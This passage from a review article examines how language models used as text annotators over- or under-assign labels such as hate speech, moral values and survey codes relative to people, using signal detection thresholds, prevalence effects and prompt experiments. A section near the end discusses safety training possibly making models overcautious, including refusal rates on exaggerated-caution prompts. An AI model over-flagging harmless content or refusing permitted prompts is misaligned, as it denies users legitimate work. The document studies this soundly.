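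With reasoning, Zephyr's miss rate on hate speech fell from 31.6% to 20.2%, and the published totals imply that its false alarm rate also fell slightly. Its total errors fell from about 136 to 107. But its estimate of prevalence went from exactly right to four percentage points too high, because misses and false alarms had previously cancelled out, and false alarms now outnumbered misses.

For sentiment, emotion and irony, Kotte reports only overall accuracy, which doesn't show whether a model over-assigned a label. The abortion result comes from 280 tweets on one topic.

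### Telling a poor eye from a low threshold

Mistral's high false alarm rate on hate speech could have two explanations. The model may be unable to tell hateful tweets from harmless ones, or it may distinguish them fairly well but apply the label on very little evidence. Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study how people detect faint signals, separates the two explanations.

The theory assumes that each text gives the annotator some amount of evidence for the label. Hateful texts tend to give more than harmless ones, but the two groups overlap. The annotator applies the label whenever the evidence exceeds a threshold. If the evidence in each group follows a bell curve of the same width, the two error rates determine two quantities:

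d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false alarm rate)

c = −½ [z(hit rate) + z(false alarm rate)]

The hit rate is the same as recall. The function z converts a rate into a position on the standard bell curve, so 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes about 1 and 16% about −1. Sensitivity, d′, is the distance between the centers of the two groups, and a d′ of 0 means the annotator can't tell them apart. The threshold, c, is measured from the midpoint between the centers. The annotator applies the label readily when c is negative and sparingly when c is positive.

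The values below are calculated from Kotte's error rates and don't appear in the paper. For Mistral on hate speech, for example, the hit rate of 94.9% converts to a z-score of 1.64 and the false alarm rate of 60.4% to 0.26. Sensitivity is the difference between the two z-scores, about 1.4, and the threshold is minus half their sum, about −0.95.

| Model | Hate speech: d′ | Hate speech: c | Offensive language: d′ | Offensive language: c |
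|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral | 1.4 | −0.95 | 1.5 | +0.24 |
| Qwen | 1.4 | −0.80 | 1.5 | +0.14 |
| Zephyr | 1.2 | +0.12 | 1.3 | +1.24 |

The models are about equally good at telling hateful tweets from others, but some apply the hateful label much more readily. If Mistral kept the same ability to tell them apart but moved its threshold to the midpoint, it would label about 46% of the tweets hateful instead of 75%, and its share of wrong labels would fall from 37% to 25%. Most of its excess hateful labels therefore come from its low threshold.

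All three models also had a much higher threshold for "offensive" than for "hate speech". This difference may come from the labels rather than the models, because the value of c depends on the reference labels, and TweetEval combines datasets that different teams labeled under different definitions. If the people who labeled hate speech used a strict definition, any model would appear to have a low threshold by comparison.

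The same calculation for the German comments gives GPT-5.2 a d′ of about 1.7 with either prompt. Its threshold is about +0.2 with two questions and −0.2 with one, though the sampling exaggerates that gap. Splitting the question seems to have made GPT-5.2 more reluctant to apply the label, but no better at telling hostile comments from others. It still over-assigned the label with the positive threshold because fewer than a quarter of the comments were hostile by the workers' standard. A threshold at the midpoint gives equal rates of false positives and misses, so when a label is uncommon, false positives outnumber misses.

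One pair of error rates can't be used to test whether the bell curves are a good description, and a change of settings may affect both sensitivity and the threshold. In *LLMs as Signal Detectors*, Cacioli (2026) found that changing the temperature, which controls how random a model's answers are, affected both on factual questions.

### Thresholds in more capable models

Kotte's models are too small to show how the strongest models behave. *Rating the Raters* (Sachdeva and Boudol, 2026) tested larger and newer ones, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, although Anthropic and OpenAI have since released stronger models. It used comments that 11,143 people had rated on ten questions, ranging from whether a comment is disrespectful to whether it calls for genocide.

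Their statistical model, a many-facet Rasch model, estimates a threshold for each annotator while allowing for how hateful each comment is and how difficult each question is. The log-odds of choosing one answer over the next milder one equal the comment's hatefulness, minus the question's difficulty, minus the annotator's threshold (called "severity"), minus a term for that step on the answer scale. A more severe annotator therefore finds fewer signs of hate.

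Across 33 models, more capable models tended to be more severe, meaning they applied these labels less readily. The correlation between severity and general capability was 0.52, so there were many exceptions, and the comparison rests on only 70 comments. It also doesn't show that the most capable models label less than people do, since a model can apply labels less readily than other models and still apply them more readily than the average person.

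The difference between the nine main models and people varied across the ten questions. Relative to the other questions, the models applied "hate speech" more readily than people did, but they had a much higher threshold for labelling a comment as dehumanizing a group, calling for violence or supporting genocide. A study could therefore find over-assignment if it asked only for an overall hate speech label, and under-assignment if it asked about incitement to violence.

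### Hate speech at its real frequency

People had labeled 43% to 50% of the texts as hateful in Kotte's sample, HateBench and the datasets that Zhang and colleagues balanced. Ordinary social media contains far less hate speech. In *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation* (Tonneau, Thurgood and colleagues, 2026), trained native speakers labeled 540,000 tweets from a single day in September 2022, with three people per tweet. On average across eight languages, 0.29% of tweets were hateful by Twitter's definition at the time.

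At that frequency, the number of tweets a model labels hateful depends almost entirely on its false alarm rate. If a model caught every hateful tweet but had a false alarm rate of 3.6%, GLM's highest for any group other than Black people, it would label about 3.9% of the tweets hateful, roughly 13 times the true share. Tonneau and colleagues ran GPT-5.1 on their tweets and found high recall but very low precision, which means it labelled many times more tweets hateful than there really were.

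The results for election posts in the previous section seem to contradict this, since models labelled them hate speech about as often as individual crowd workers did. But election posts are probably angrier than the average tweet, and those workers had no training, unlike the annotators in Tonneau and colleagues' study.

Raising the cutoff can't solve the problem either when hate speech is so rare. Tonneau and colleagues also tested older, specially trained classifiers, which give each tweet a score and let the user choose the cutoff. No cutoff achieved both high precision and high recall in any language. Even among the 0.5% of tweets with the highest scores, an average of 38% were merely offensive, meaning they contained swearing or aggression but no attack on a protected group.

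## On which tasks do models assign fewer labels than people?

Researchers have reported that models assign some labels less often than people do, including moral values in social media posts, rare codes in teaching dialogues and catch-all categories in surveys. Some of this gap is real, but some depends on how the researchers built the reference labels.

### Moral values

Moral foundations theory, from psychology, sorts moral concerns into care, fairness, loyalty, authority and sanctity. "Stand with our troops" expresses loyalty, for example, and calling marriage sacred expresses sanctity. Skórski and Landowska (2025), in *The Moral Gap of Large Language Models*, tested five models, all since replaced, on about 35,000 tweets and 18,000 Reddit comments that trained annotators had labeled. They report that the models missed 58% to 90% of the texts labeled with loyalty or sanctity, and conclude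 that models systematically under-detect moral content. (One result falls just outside that range. Claude Sonnet 4 missed 53.5% of the Reddit comments labeled with loyalty.)

A high miss rate doesn't always mean fewer labels, so the table gives recall divided by precision, the number of model labels per reference label:

| Value | Twitter: Claude Sonnet 4 | Twitter: o4-mini | Reddit: Claude Sonnet 4 | Reddit: o4-mini |
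|---|---|---|---|---|
| Care | 1.23 | 0.92 | 1.23 | 0.97 |
| Fairness | 1.04 | 0.91 | 0.96 | 0.72 |
| Authority | 0.71 | 0.61 | 1.03 | 0.61 |
| Loyalty | 0.52 | 0.50 | 1.31 | 0.81 |
| Sanctity | 0.68 | 0.62 | 0.86 | 0.80 |

On Twitter, both models clearly under-assigned authority, loyalty and sanctity. On Reddit, Claude Sonnet 4 over-assigned loyalty by 31%, although it missed more than half of the comments with that label. Its false alarm rate for loyalty was similar on the two sites, at 8% and 10%, but the published rates imply that about 30% of tweets had the loyalty label, compared with 11% of Reddit comments. Because a smaller share of Reddit comments had the label, the model's false alarms outnumbered its misses there.

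Changing the prompt could reverse the result. With the plain prompt, Claude Sonnet 3.7 assigned loyalty to fewer than half as many tweets as the reference did. With a prompt that encouraged models to find more values, it assigned loyalty to 18% more tweets than the reference and 3.7 times as many Reddit comments.

But the models' threshold doesn't explain all their errors. Skórski and Landowska also trained DeBERTa, a much smaller model, on part of the human labels. At the same false alarm rate, DeBERTa found more of the texts that people had labeled than the larger models did. It had an advantage, since it had learned these annotators' habits.

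### The same authors, the opposite conclusion

The same two authors then compared models with individual annotators in *Beyond Human Judgment* (Skorski and Landowska, 2025). They used both collections again, added passages from news articles, and tested Claude Sonnet 4, DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 4 Maverick. Newer models have also replaced these three.

| Average across values and collections | Miss rate | False alarm rate |
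|---|---|---|
| Language models | 19.4% | 16.1% |
| Individual annotators | 52.7% | 10.1% |

These models had fewer misses and more false alarms than the average person, so they must have applied the labels more often. Claude Sonnet 4's miss rate for loyalty on Reddit was 8.7%, down from 53.5% in *The Moral Gap*.

Much of the contrast comes from how the reference labels were made. *The Moral Gap* counted a value as present if any annotator had marked it. *Beyond Human Judgment* used a Bayesian model that jointly estimates how likely each text is to carry the label and how often each annotator misses it or raises a false alarm. The model gives more weight to marks from annotators who seldom raise false alarms, and less weight to missing marks from annotators who often miss the label.

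To see how much the rule can matter, suppose that 100 of 1,000 texts really express loyalty, and that three annotators and a model label them with the average error rates above, all making their mistakes independently. Each annotator marks about 47 of the 100 loyal texts and 91 of the 900 others, or 138 in total. The model marks 81 and 145, or 226 in total.

The any-annotator rule counts every text that at least one of the three annotators marks, so it includes all their false alarms. The resulting reference has 331 texts, of which 85 are loyal and 246 are not. The model marked only about 108 of these, so its miss rate appears to be 67%.

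| Reference | Texts with the label | Model labels per reference label | Model's apparent miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| True labels | 100 | 2.3 | 19% |
| One annotator | 138 | 1.6 | 62% |
| Majority of three | 72 | 3.1 | 43% |
| Any of three | 331 | 0.7 | 67% |

The model's labels are the same in every row, but it assigns three times as many labels as people under one rule and a third fewer under another. The effect is probably smaller in practice, because annotators tend to have trouble with the same ambiguous texts. On real data, *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* kept the models' labels fixed and replaced the individual coders with their majority vote, which raised Krippendorff's alpha between models and people by 0.08 on average.

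The reference rule can't explain the whole difference between the two moral-values studies. In *Beyond Human Judgment*, Claude applied the loyalty label to an estimated 19.5% of the Reddit comments that didn't warrant it and 91.3% of those that did, so it must have applied the label to at least 19.5% of all comments. The figures in *The Moral Gap* imply a rate of only about 14%. Claude therefore applied the label more often in *Beyond Human Judgment*, presumably because the prompt was different.

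The Bayesian estimate isn't a neutral standard either. It treats disagreement as error, even where two readings are reasonable, and it includes the language model as an extra annotator, so the model's labels affect what counts as true. Skorski and Landowska also asked an expert to review posts in which models had found much more moral content than people had. The expert usually sided with the models, but Skorski and Landowska had chosen the posts for that disagreement. In one, a commenter urges someone to call the police about a stolen cat. No human annotator had marked any moral value, while Claude marked care, fairness and authority, the last because the comment appealed to the police.

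### Rare codes in teaching dialogues

*When LLMs Fall Short in Deductive Coding* (Li, Tang and colleagues, 2026) studied conversations in which medical students questioned a patient simulated by ChatGPT. Two medical experts had labeled the students' questions using twelve codes. Routine background questions made up 54% of the data, while eight of the codes made up less than 3% each. Some of these rare codes matter most to teachers because they capture clinical reasoning. For instance, "Does the pain get worse when climbing stairs?" tests a hypothesis about the cause of the pain.

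Four language models, including GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3.1, agreed fairly well with the experts on routine questions (kappa 0.57 to 0.75). They agreed much less on hypothesis-testing questions (0.11 to 0.19) and on questions the student had already asked (0 to 0.13). Small classifiers trained on the experts' codes also scored zero on several rare codes until the team gave those codes more weight in training.

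Li and colleagues conclude that language models systematically neglect rare codes. But kappa doesn't show whether models assign a code too often or too rarely, and another of their tests points to over-assignment. GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini judged 500 questions against each of the twelve codes separately, which made 6,000 yes-or-no decisions. About 60% of the answers were "no", which the paper calls a negativity bias, but about 92% should have been "no" because a question usually has only one code. The models answered "yes" roughly 2,400 times, when about 500 "yes" answers would have been correct. They often applied three of the most common codes, although none of the 500 questions had any of them.

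Both results make sense if the models favor broad codes. When a prompt asks for the single best code, a broad code such as "routine background question" can displace a narrower one. When each code gets a separate yes-or-no decision, the model can assign both, so the total rises. The models most often mislabeled hypothesis-testing questions as these broader types. When Li and colleagues used only questions with rare codes and removed the most common codes from the list, GPT-4o's kappa for hypothesis-testing questions rose from 0.15 to 0.55. Part of that increase will have come from the new sample, in which these questions were more common.

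A rare code isn't necessarily hard for a model. In a second dataset, of students' questions about revising an essay, only seven questions asked for an example, and DeepSeek-V3.1 reached a kappa of 0.93 on them. The most common type was questions that asked for a judgement or advice. There were 163 of these, and no model scored above 0.44 on them. The models often confused them with requests, which are close in meaning.

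### Answers that fit no category

Survey coders also need a category for answers that don't give a usable reason. *Using Large Language Models for Coding German Open-Ended Survey Responses* (von der Heyde, Haensch and colleagues, 2025), the published version of *AIn't Nothing But a Survey?*, had GPT-4o and two smaller models, all since replaced, place each answer in exactly one of 22 categories. These included "Other", for meaningful answers that fit nowhere else, and "No reason", for answers such as "don't know" or "???".

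People put 255 of the 5,072 answers in "other". GPT-4o, given only the category names, put 17 answers there, and only five of them were among the 255. It put most of the other 250 in categories that name a specific reason, including 40 in "help society", 36 in "tell opinion" and 28 in "learning". When each text gets exactly one label, using one category less often than people do means using others more often, and the size of small categories can change a lot. GPT-4o put 56 answers in the category for helping politicians, compared with 22 for people, and 21 of the 56 were answers that people had put in "other".

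The totals for "no reason" were much closer, at 417 for GPT-4o and 359 for people, but the two agreed on only 134 answers. People had coded 270 of GPT-4o's "no reason" answers as taking part for the incentive. GPT-4o also gave no valid label to 219 answers that people had coded as "no reason". Von der Heyde and colleagues suggest that models often treated blanks and fillers such as "xxx" as if there were nothing to classify.

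Better prompts brought GPT-4o's use of "other" only partly into line. Fine-tuning, which means training the model further on labeled examples, worked much better:

| GPT-4o received | "Other", people | "Other", GPT-4o | In common |
|---|---|---|---|
| Category names only | 255 | 17 | 5 |
| Names and descriptions | 255 | 183 | 16 |
| Names and one example each | 255 | 76 | 29 |
| Fine-tuning on 4,048 coded answers (tested on 1,024 others) | 51 | 45 | 34 |

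The prompt told the models to make their best guess "even if it is hard", which discourages them from using a catch-all category. *MultiSoc-4D* gave the opposite instruction, telling models to choose "Other", "Neutral" or "No" when a Bengali post was unclear. People labeled the topic of 291 of 500 posts "Other", while ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok each used that label for 390 to 441 posts. Claude had the same instructions but used "Other" for only 169 posts. It also labeled 231 posts negative, compared with 90 for people, so the instruction alone doesn't determine the result.

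Wording had a similar effect on recent models in a test of factual labels. In *When the Text Is Silent*, Wang and Song (2026) gave three models short texts that didn't mention a person's occupation, and told them to answer "cannot determine" when the text gave no evidence. GPT-5.6 Luna supplied a celebrity's occupation 17 percentage points more often when the person had that celebrity's name than when the name was invented. Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash didn't do this. Promising a bonus for every specific label made such answers 12.4 points more common.

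### Which labels models leave out

Models and people differ little on labels that a text states outright. In the German survey, GPT-4o found 385 answers about fun and people found 376, and both found 27 about anonymity. The gaps are larger for labels that depend on interpretation, but models assign some of these labels more often than people do and others less often. For example, they over-assigned exhaustion among Dutch nurses and under-assigned loyalty on Twitter.

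How common a label is in the reference affects whether models assign it more or less often than people do. Misses affect the count more for common labels, such as loyalty on Twitter or opposition to abortion in Kotte's audit, while false alarms affect it more for rare ones. The exception is when the model must choose a single label and picks a broader one instead of the rare one.

It is less clear whether models treat morally loaded labels differently from neutral ones. Models over-assigned "hate speech" in several studies, but in *Rating the Raters* they were less likely than people to say that a comment dehumanized a group or called for violence, and those labels are at least as loaded. None of these studies varied how loaded a label sounded while keeping its definition and the texts the same. The evidence on under-assignment comes almost entirely from older models. Wang and Song tested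 recent models, but on labeling occupations, which are matters of fact, so their results can't show whether newer models still under-assign subjective labels such as loyalty or sarcasm.

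## Why do models' label rates differ from people's?

Prevalence and the choice of reference labels partly explain the gap between models' label counts and people's, but not why a model calls a particular harmless comment toxic. Researchers have suggested that models react to certain topics or words, label whatever a text mentions, apply their own definitions, respond to the format of the question, or are overcautious because of safety training. Experiments show that words, definitions and the examples in a prompt all affect a model's labels. The evidence for the other explanations is much weaker.

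### Offensive words, topics and pronouns

The simplest explanation is that models react to swearing and insults. *Probing Association Biases in LLM Moderation Over-Sensitivity* (Wang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) tested this on comments that people had judged harmless, separating those with offensive terms from those without. GPT-4o, which has since been replaced, labelled each comment as toxic or not. The percentages below are calculated from the published counts.

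| Dataset | False alarm rate, with offensive terms | False alarm rate, without | Share of false alarms without offensive terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| IsHate | 73% | 8% | 26% |
| SBIC | 36% | 7% | 42% |
| Civil Comments | 49% | 6% | 70% |

Offensive terms made a false alarm five to nine times as likely, but according to Wang and colleagues, roughly half of false alarms contained no such term. This share varies a lot between datasets. It is highest in Civil Comments, a collection of comments from news sites, because fewer than 5% of the harmless comments there had an offensive term. All eleven models that labeled this dataset raised false alarms more often when offensive terms were present. Larger models had lower false alarm rates than smaller ones.

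Asking the models to explain their labels didn't help much. GPT's explanation for flagging "Can you read?" was that the writer probably meant to belittle someone. Wang and colleagues therefore tried an indirect method, scenario elicitation, asking each model to describe who most likely wrote a comment and in what situation. For "Silence would suit you better", GPT-4 Turbo described someone in a heated forum debate. The team collected scenarios from GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama 3.1 8B for up to 5,000 false alarms per model, all short comments without offensive terms.

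They then measured which topics the scenarios added. An embedding model, which turns texts into lists of numbers so that a computer can compare their meanings, scored how close each topic was to the comment and to the scenario:

gap = similarity(topic, scenario) − similarity(topic, comment)

The topic amplification index is the share of comments with a positive gap minus the share with a negative one, estimated from a smoothed curve. If "politics" is closer to the scenario in 80% of cases and to the comment in 20%, the index is 0.6. A high index could simply mean that a model tends to imagine political arguments, so the team also calculated it for harmless comments that the model had labeled correctly. In all three models, the index for debate, conspiracy and politics was higher for the false alarms than for these comments. The differences for racial and gender topics were much smaller.

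GPT-4 Turbo had the fewest false alarms of the three models but the strongest topic skew. A comparison of three models is too small to show that larger models generally have stronger associations. The method also favors positive differences, because the team took its main topics from the false alarm scenarios. An argumentative comment could also both attract a toxic label and suggest a debate, without the topic causing the label.

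To test causation, Wang and colleagues put different introductions before the same 5,000 harmless comments. One read "In a discussion about politics, a politician commented:", and the neutral version replaced "politics" with "something" and "a politician" with "someone". The table lists the false alarm rates.

| Topic and speaker in the introduction | GPT-4 Turbo | GPT-3.5 Turbo | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
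| Something, someone | 0.60% | 0.98% | 5.56% |
| Workplace, a colleague | 0.74% | 1.34% | 5.02% |
| Politics, a politician | 0.86% | 1.88% | 6.16% |
| Politics, a Democrat | 0.60% | 1.36% | 5.74% |
| Politics, a Republican | 0.76% | 2.14% | 6.62% |

Since the comments were identical, the introductions must have caused any difference beyond chance. The effects are small, at most 1.2 percentage points, although the Republican introduction more than doubled GPT-3.5's rate. Topic alone doesn't explain them, because the last two introductions differ only in the speaker, yet GPT-3.5's and Llama's rates differ between these two by about as much as between the politician and neutral versions, or more. Nobody asked people to label the comments with these introductions, so we don't know whether people would react the same way.

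The word "you" has a much larger effect. In *"You" Is Not Toxic* (Yue and Vance, 2026), the recent model Claude Haiku 5.5 labeled 1.25 million comments from Civil Comments, using the same question and definitions as the original crowd raters. Haiku called 22% of the comments toxic, while a majority of raters called 7.6% toxic. Among comments that the majority considered non-toxic, Haiku flagged 12% of those without a "you" and 51% of those with four or more second-person words. A single crowd rater flagged 6% and 10%, respectively. Haiku called "I recommend you also read this awesome article" toxic, but not the same sentence with "they" in place of "you".

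All seven models in the study, including Claude Sonnet 5.5 and five older open models, over-flagged comments containing "you". A low threshold doesn't fully explain this. When Yue and Vance let each model flag only as many comments as the crowd had, the models' false alarm rates were still 3.3 to 5.1 times as high for comments with at least four second-person words as for comments with none.

Replies deeper in a thread address someone more often. Haiku labeled more comments toxic at each deeper level, while the crowd labeled slightly fewer. To test whether direct address causes this discrepancy, Yue and Vance also changed "you" to the third person, which removed about two thirds of it. Showing Haiku the comment that each reply answers made the discrepancy among replies larger, so missing context does not seem to explain it.

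Several of the false alarms that Wang and colleagues quote contain "you", including "Yes you are" and "Can you read?". Their analysis didn't control for the pronoun, so "you" may account for part of the association with debate. But it can't explain all the extra labels, since Haiku flagged non-toxic comments without "you" about twice as often as a single rater did.

### What a text mentions and what matters in it

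In the Dutch study of newspaper articles about nurses, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro applied about a third more codes than people did. Van den Berkmortel and colleagues suggest that the models coded a concept wherever it appeared, whereas the researchers coded it only when it mattered to the story. If so, a model would code exhaustion when an article about a hospital's budget mentions in passing that staff are tired, but a person might not.

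The researchers' choices show that people do select by importance. When they developed their themes, they deliberately gave less weight to the portrayal of nurses as heroes because they had already studied the material for a related project. Both models made it a main theme. But the researchers made this choice while creating the codes, before anyone applied a fixed codebook, so it doesn't explain the difference in counts.

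Van den Berkmortel and colleagues rely mainly on the counts to support that explanation, but the counts have other possible explanations. They acknowledge that the models may have divided the text into smaller passages. A low threshold for applying a code would also produce extra codes. If the models had simply coded every mention, they should have used every code at least as often as people did, but both models used "Problem-solving" less often. Some of the models' extra codes were also for things the text didn't mention, such as exhausted nurses in a sentence about paperwork.

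Researchers could test this explanation directly by having people judge each passage twice, once for whether it mentions the concept and once for whether the concept matters to the article, and then checking which set of judgements the models' labels match more closely. They could also ask a second group of coders to mark every mention. If that group's totals rose to the models' level, the explanation would be much more convincing. Without such tests, it remains a reasonable guess based on 31 articles.

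### The model's own idea of "toxic"

One label can have several definitions. *The Hidden Assumptions Behind AI Labels* (Casanova, Kocielnik and Alvarez, 2026) illustrates this with the comment "You are awful at this", which may count as toxic in an online game but isn't hate speech, because it targets no protected group. A model's training data includes a lot of text about toxicity, so the model may apply a definition it learned there instead of the one in the prompt.

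*On the Limits of LLM Adaptability* (2026) tested nine models, all since replaced, on datasets that define toxic, hateful or offensive content differently. It first asked each model to describe the concept in its own words, then measured how close the description was to the dataset's definition by averaging similarity scores from six embedding models. It calls the result definition-specific familiarity.

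Models with higher familiarity labeled more accurately, with a correlation of 0.41 across 54 model-dataset pairs after controlling for differences between datasets. The ability to reproduce texts from the datasets, a sign of memorization, wasn't linked to higher accuracy. The correlation supports the idea that a model's own concept matters but doesn't prove it, because the calculation doesn't control for the model's general ability. A stronger model might both describe concepts better and label texts better. The correlation also concerns accuracy, so it doesn't show whether a mismatch leads to too many labels or too few.

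Casanova and colleagues got clearer evidence on label rates by deliberately giving models the wrong definition. With narrow definitions of hate speech, which require an attack on a group's identity, the models under-assigned the label by 7 to 12 percentage points on average. With broad definitions that cover rudeness or veiled insults, they over-assigned it by 9 to 13 points. The definitions clearly affected the models' labels, but the models were about as confident with a wrong definition as with the right one.

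Many individual decisions were harder to change. When a model had labeled a text wrongly without a definition, adding definitions, examples or both corrected the label only 34.8% of the time, and only 20.8% of the time when the model had been more than 90% confident. Casanova and colleagues attribute this to the models' existing concepts. But some of the human labels may not follow the dataset's own definition, and in those cases a better prompt shouldn't change the model's label to match.

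So a definition can change how many texts a model labels without making it label the same texts as people. Even with the raters' own definitions, Haiku labeled nearly three times as many comments toxic as the raters did.

Similarly, *The Strong Pull of Prior Knowledge* (2024) found that models' existing ideas about emotions constrained their labels even when the examples in the prompt supported different ones, and that the effect was stronger in larger models. Casanova and colleagues, however, found no steady relation between a model's size and the share of its errors that additional instructions corrected. The share was 44% for Mistral Small (24 billion parameters) and 31% for Llama 3.1 (70 billion).

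### A list of labels or one question for each

When a text can have several labels, a researcher can ask a model to list all that apply or ask a separate yes-or-no question about each. *Large Language Models Do Multi-Label Classification Differently* (Ma, Chochlakis and colleagues, 2025) studied how models produce a list by examining the probabilities inside Llama 3 models as they labeled texts for emotions and moral values. Newer models have since overtaken Llama 3.

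A language model writes its answer piece by piece, giving every possible next piece a probability. These probabilities must add up to 100%, so if "sadness" gets 95%, at most 5% is left for "anger", even when the text is both sad and angry. Ma and colleagues found that nearly all the probability usually went to one label, especially in larger models and those with further training. Once the model had written that label, nearly all the probability went to another label.

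Models choose labels one at a time. If they weighed all the labels at the start, the label ranked second at the first step should usually come next. On tweets labeled for eleven emotions, it did not in 48% to 69% of cases, depending on the model. A label passed over in this way usually never appeared in the answer.

Ma and colleagues found little difference between a model's probabilities when it was about to stop and when it was about to add another label. But the model gave several labels more often when more of the ten examples in the prompt had several labels. A researcher who chooses such examples may therefore raise the label count without changing the codebook or the texts.

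This process can produce too few labels as well as too many. In *SATA-BENCH* (2025), a test of questions with several correct answers, nearly all models selected too few, and the shortfall grew with the number of correct answers. The list format alone therefore can't explain why models over-assigned labels in the survey studies.

Asking about each label separately removes the competition between labels, but every question is another chance to assign a wrong one. If one of twelve codes fits a text and the model wrongly assigns each of the others 10% of the time, it will add an average of 1.1 wrong codes per text, more than the number of correct ones. Earlier results fit this pattern. GPT-4o over-assigned codes in the medical education study, which asked about each code separately, but not when it coded interviews freely. However, those studies differed in much more than the format.

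*RBCorr* (2026) found that all the models it tested leaned moderately toward "no" on yes-or-no questions. This does not necessarily contradict the explanation above, because a model can answer "no" most of the time and still say "yes" too often, as happened with the teaching dialogues.

Ma and colleagues also asked separately whether each label was "reasonable" for the text. With this format, the 70-billion-parameter model's F1, a score that combines precision and recall, rose from 0.39 to 0.43 for emotions but fell from 0.59 to 0.51 for moral values. They don't report how many labels each format produced, but the total distance between the 8-billion-parameter model's probabilities and the shares of people choosing each of seven emotions rose from 1.49 to 3.21. People seldom see more than one or two emotions in a comment, so a distance that large suggests that the model gave considerable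 probability to emotions few people had chosen. The wording may have contributed, since an annotator wouldn't necessarily apply every reasonable label.

To measure the effect of format, researchers would need the same model and the same people to label the same texts in both formats. People might also give more labels when they have to consider each one separately, so the format could raise both counts without necessarily widening the gap between them.

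### Safety training and social desirability

After a model has learned from large amounts of text, developers train it further to follow instructions and avoid harmful answers, a stage called post-training. If post-training penalizes missed harm more than excessive caution, the model may learn to treat doubtful texts as harmful. Wang and colleagues mention safety training as one possible source of the topic associations, but they didn't test it.

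Post-training might also favor answers that sound socially acceptable, which could make a model avoid harsh labels and apply flattering ones too readily. Overcaution should instead make a model apply "hateful" too often.

Comparisons between existing models can't isolate these effects. The three models in Kotte's audit had very different thresholds, but they also differed in other parts of their training. Casanova and colleagues couldn't isolate the effects either, because all nine of their models had been through instruction training. They say that finding the responsible stage requires comparing the same model before and after post-training. The direction of the effect is also uncertain. *Diagnosing Hate Speech Classification* (2024) argues that safety training made models worse at detecting obvious racial slurs, which would lead to fewer labels.

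A few studies have compared matched versions of a model, though on other questions. *Discrete Diffusion Language Models Are Training-Free Multi-Label Classifiers* (2026) had two versions of LLaDA label news articles by topic. The average gap between the model's label rates and the reference rates was 10.5 percentage points for the base version and 5.5 for the version trained to follow instructions. *RBCorr* likewise found less bias toward particular answers in instruction-tuned models. These results suggest that instruction training can bring label rates closer to the reference, but they provide little evidence about safety training or subjective labels.

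*Who Pays More for Safety?* (2026) compared refusal rates, not label rates, in versions of the same models with and without safety alignment. On English prompts from XSTest, a test for exaggerated caution, Gemma 3 27B refused 15% with alignment and 1% without. Llama 3.3 70B refused 7% with alignment and 8% without. If labeling works the same way, safety training could change label rates a lot in one model and hardly at all in another.

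A model can become more or less likely to apply a label with little change in its accuracy. In *Ideology-Based LLMs for Content Moderation* (2025), giving a model different political personas changed how readily it labeled content harmful, while overall accuracy stayed about the same. Post-training could have a similar effect, but results from personas in prompts are only indirect evidence for that.

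To isolate the effect of safety training, researchers could train two copies of one base model to follow the same instructions. One copy would also receive safety examples, and the other an equal number of neutral examples. Both would label the same texts with the same codebook, and the researchers would repeat the experiment with several base models. The labels should include "hate speech", a flattering label such as "generous" and a neutral one such as "mentions a sport", all about equally common in the texts.

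If safety training makes models overcautious, the copy with safety examples should have a lower threshold for "hate speech" but not for "mentions a sport", and its ability to tell hateful texts from harmless ones should stay about the same. If safety training makes models more agreeable, the clearest sign would be a lower threshold for "generous". A lower threshold for every label would mean that the safety examples had made the model more likely to assign labels in general.

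## Are models' judgements more uniform than people's?

Models' judgements are often more uniform than people's, but it depends on the kind of uniformity. One model may give a text the same label every time, and different models may give it the same label. A model may also use only part of a rating scale, or fail to predict which texts people will disagree about. Models usually repeat their own labels more reliably than people do, and different models share many errors. The evidence is more mixed on whether models agree with each other more than people do, and on whether they use less of the scale.

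### One model, asked again

In Gilardi and colleagues' study, two runs of GPT-3.5 matched more often than two trained annotators did. But two people can differ in more ways than two runs of one model, so it is fairer to compare the model with people who do the task twice. In *From Citations to Contributions* (2026), human annotators and Claude Sonnet 4.6 each scored the sections of the same 50 research papers in two rounds. The rank correlation between rounds was 0.95 for Claude and 0.89 for the people.

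Other models are much less stable. *Rating Roulette* (2025) tested models three times on MT-Bench, a set of chatbot conversations. Qwen 3 was the most reliable, yet it gave the same judgement in all three runs for only 61% of cases.

Stability also depends on the task. *Comparing large language models and human annotators in latent content analysis* (Bojić, Zagovora and colleagues, 2025) tested seven models, all since replaced, on 100 short texts, with 25 each for sentiment, political leaning, emotional intensity and sarcasm. The models scored the texts from 1 to 5 on three consecutive days. GPT-4o used two prompts, making eight variants in all. The intraclass correlation is close to 1 when a text gets similar scores each time, and close to 0 when one day's scores barely predict the next day's. Every variant reached at least 0.99 on sentiment. On sarcasm, the correlation ranged from 0.84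 for GPT-3.5 to −0.07 for Gemini, with GPT-4 at 0.30.

### Different models, the same answers

Bojić and colleagues also had 33 people from 18 European countries, most of them academics, score the texts. The table gives Krippendorff's alpha within each group.

| Quality scored | People | Models |
|---|---|---|
| Sentiment | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Political leaning | 0.55 | 0.80 |
| Emotional intensity | 0.65 | 0.85 |
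| Sarcasm | 0.25 | 0.25 |

The models agreed with each other more than people did on two of the four qualities. The study's significance tests treat the 24 model runs (eight variants on three days) as separate raters. If the agreement scores (alphas) do too, part of the models' higher agreement may reflect each variant's consistency from day to day.

Some of the disagreement between people about politics may also have been reasonable. The researchers intended "Universal healthcare is essential for a just and equitable society" as a strongly left-wing statement. Conservative parties in many European countries also support universal healthcare, so a reader from one of those countries could reasonably place the statement nearer the center.

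The models could agree with each other and still differ from people. Their agreement on emotional intensity was high (alpha 0.85), yet it was the only quality on which their average score differed significantly from people's (3.19 versus 3.44). GPT-4 came very close to the human average, while GPT-3.5, Mixtral and Gemini scored clearly lower.

*The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (Mukherjee, Hamna and colleagues, 2026) measured agreement among models, among people, and between models and people. Five models, including Grok 4 and DeepSeek-R1, scored 1,182 AI-written answers in eight Indian languages, and three people scored each answer. The table shows average correlations between pairs of raters.

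| What they scored | Two models | Two people | A model and a person | Model–person as share of person–person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task quality | 0.53 | 0.47 | 0.42 | 88% |
| Linguistic acceptability | 0.36 | 0.36 | 0.21 | 58% |
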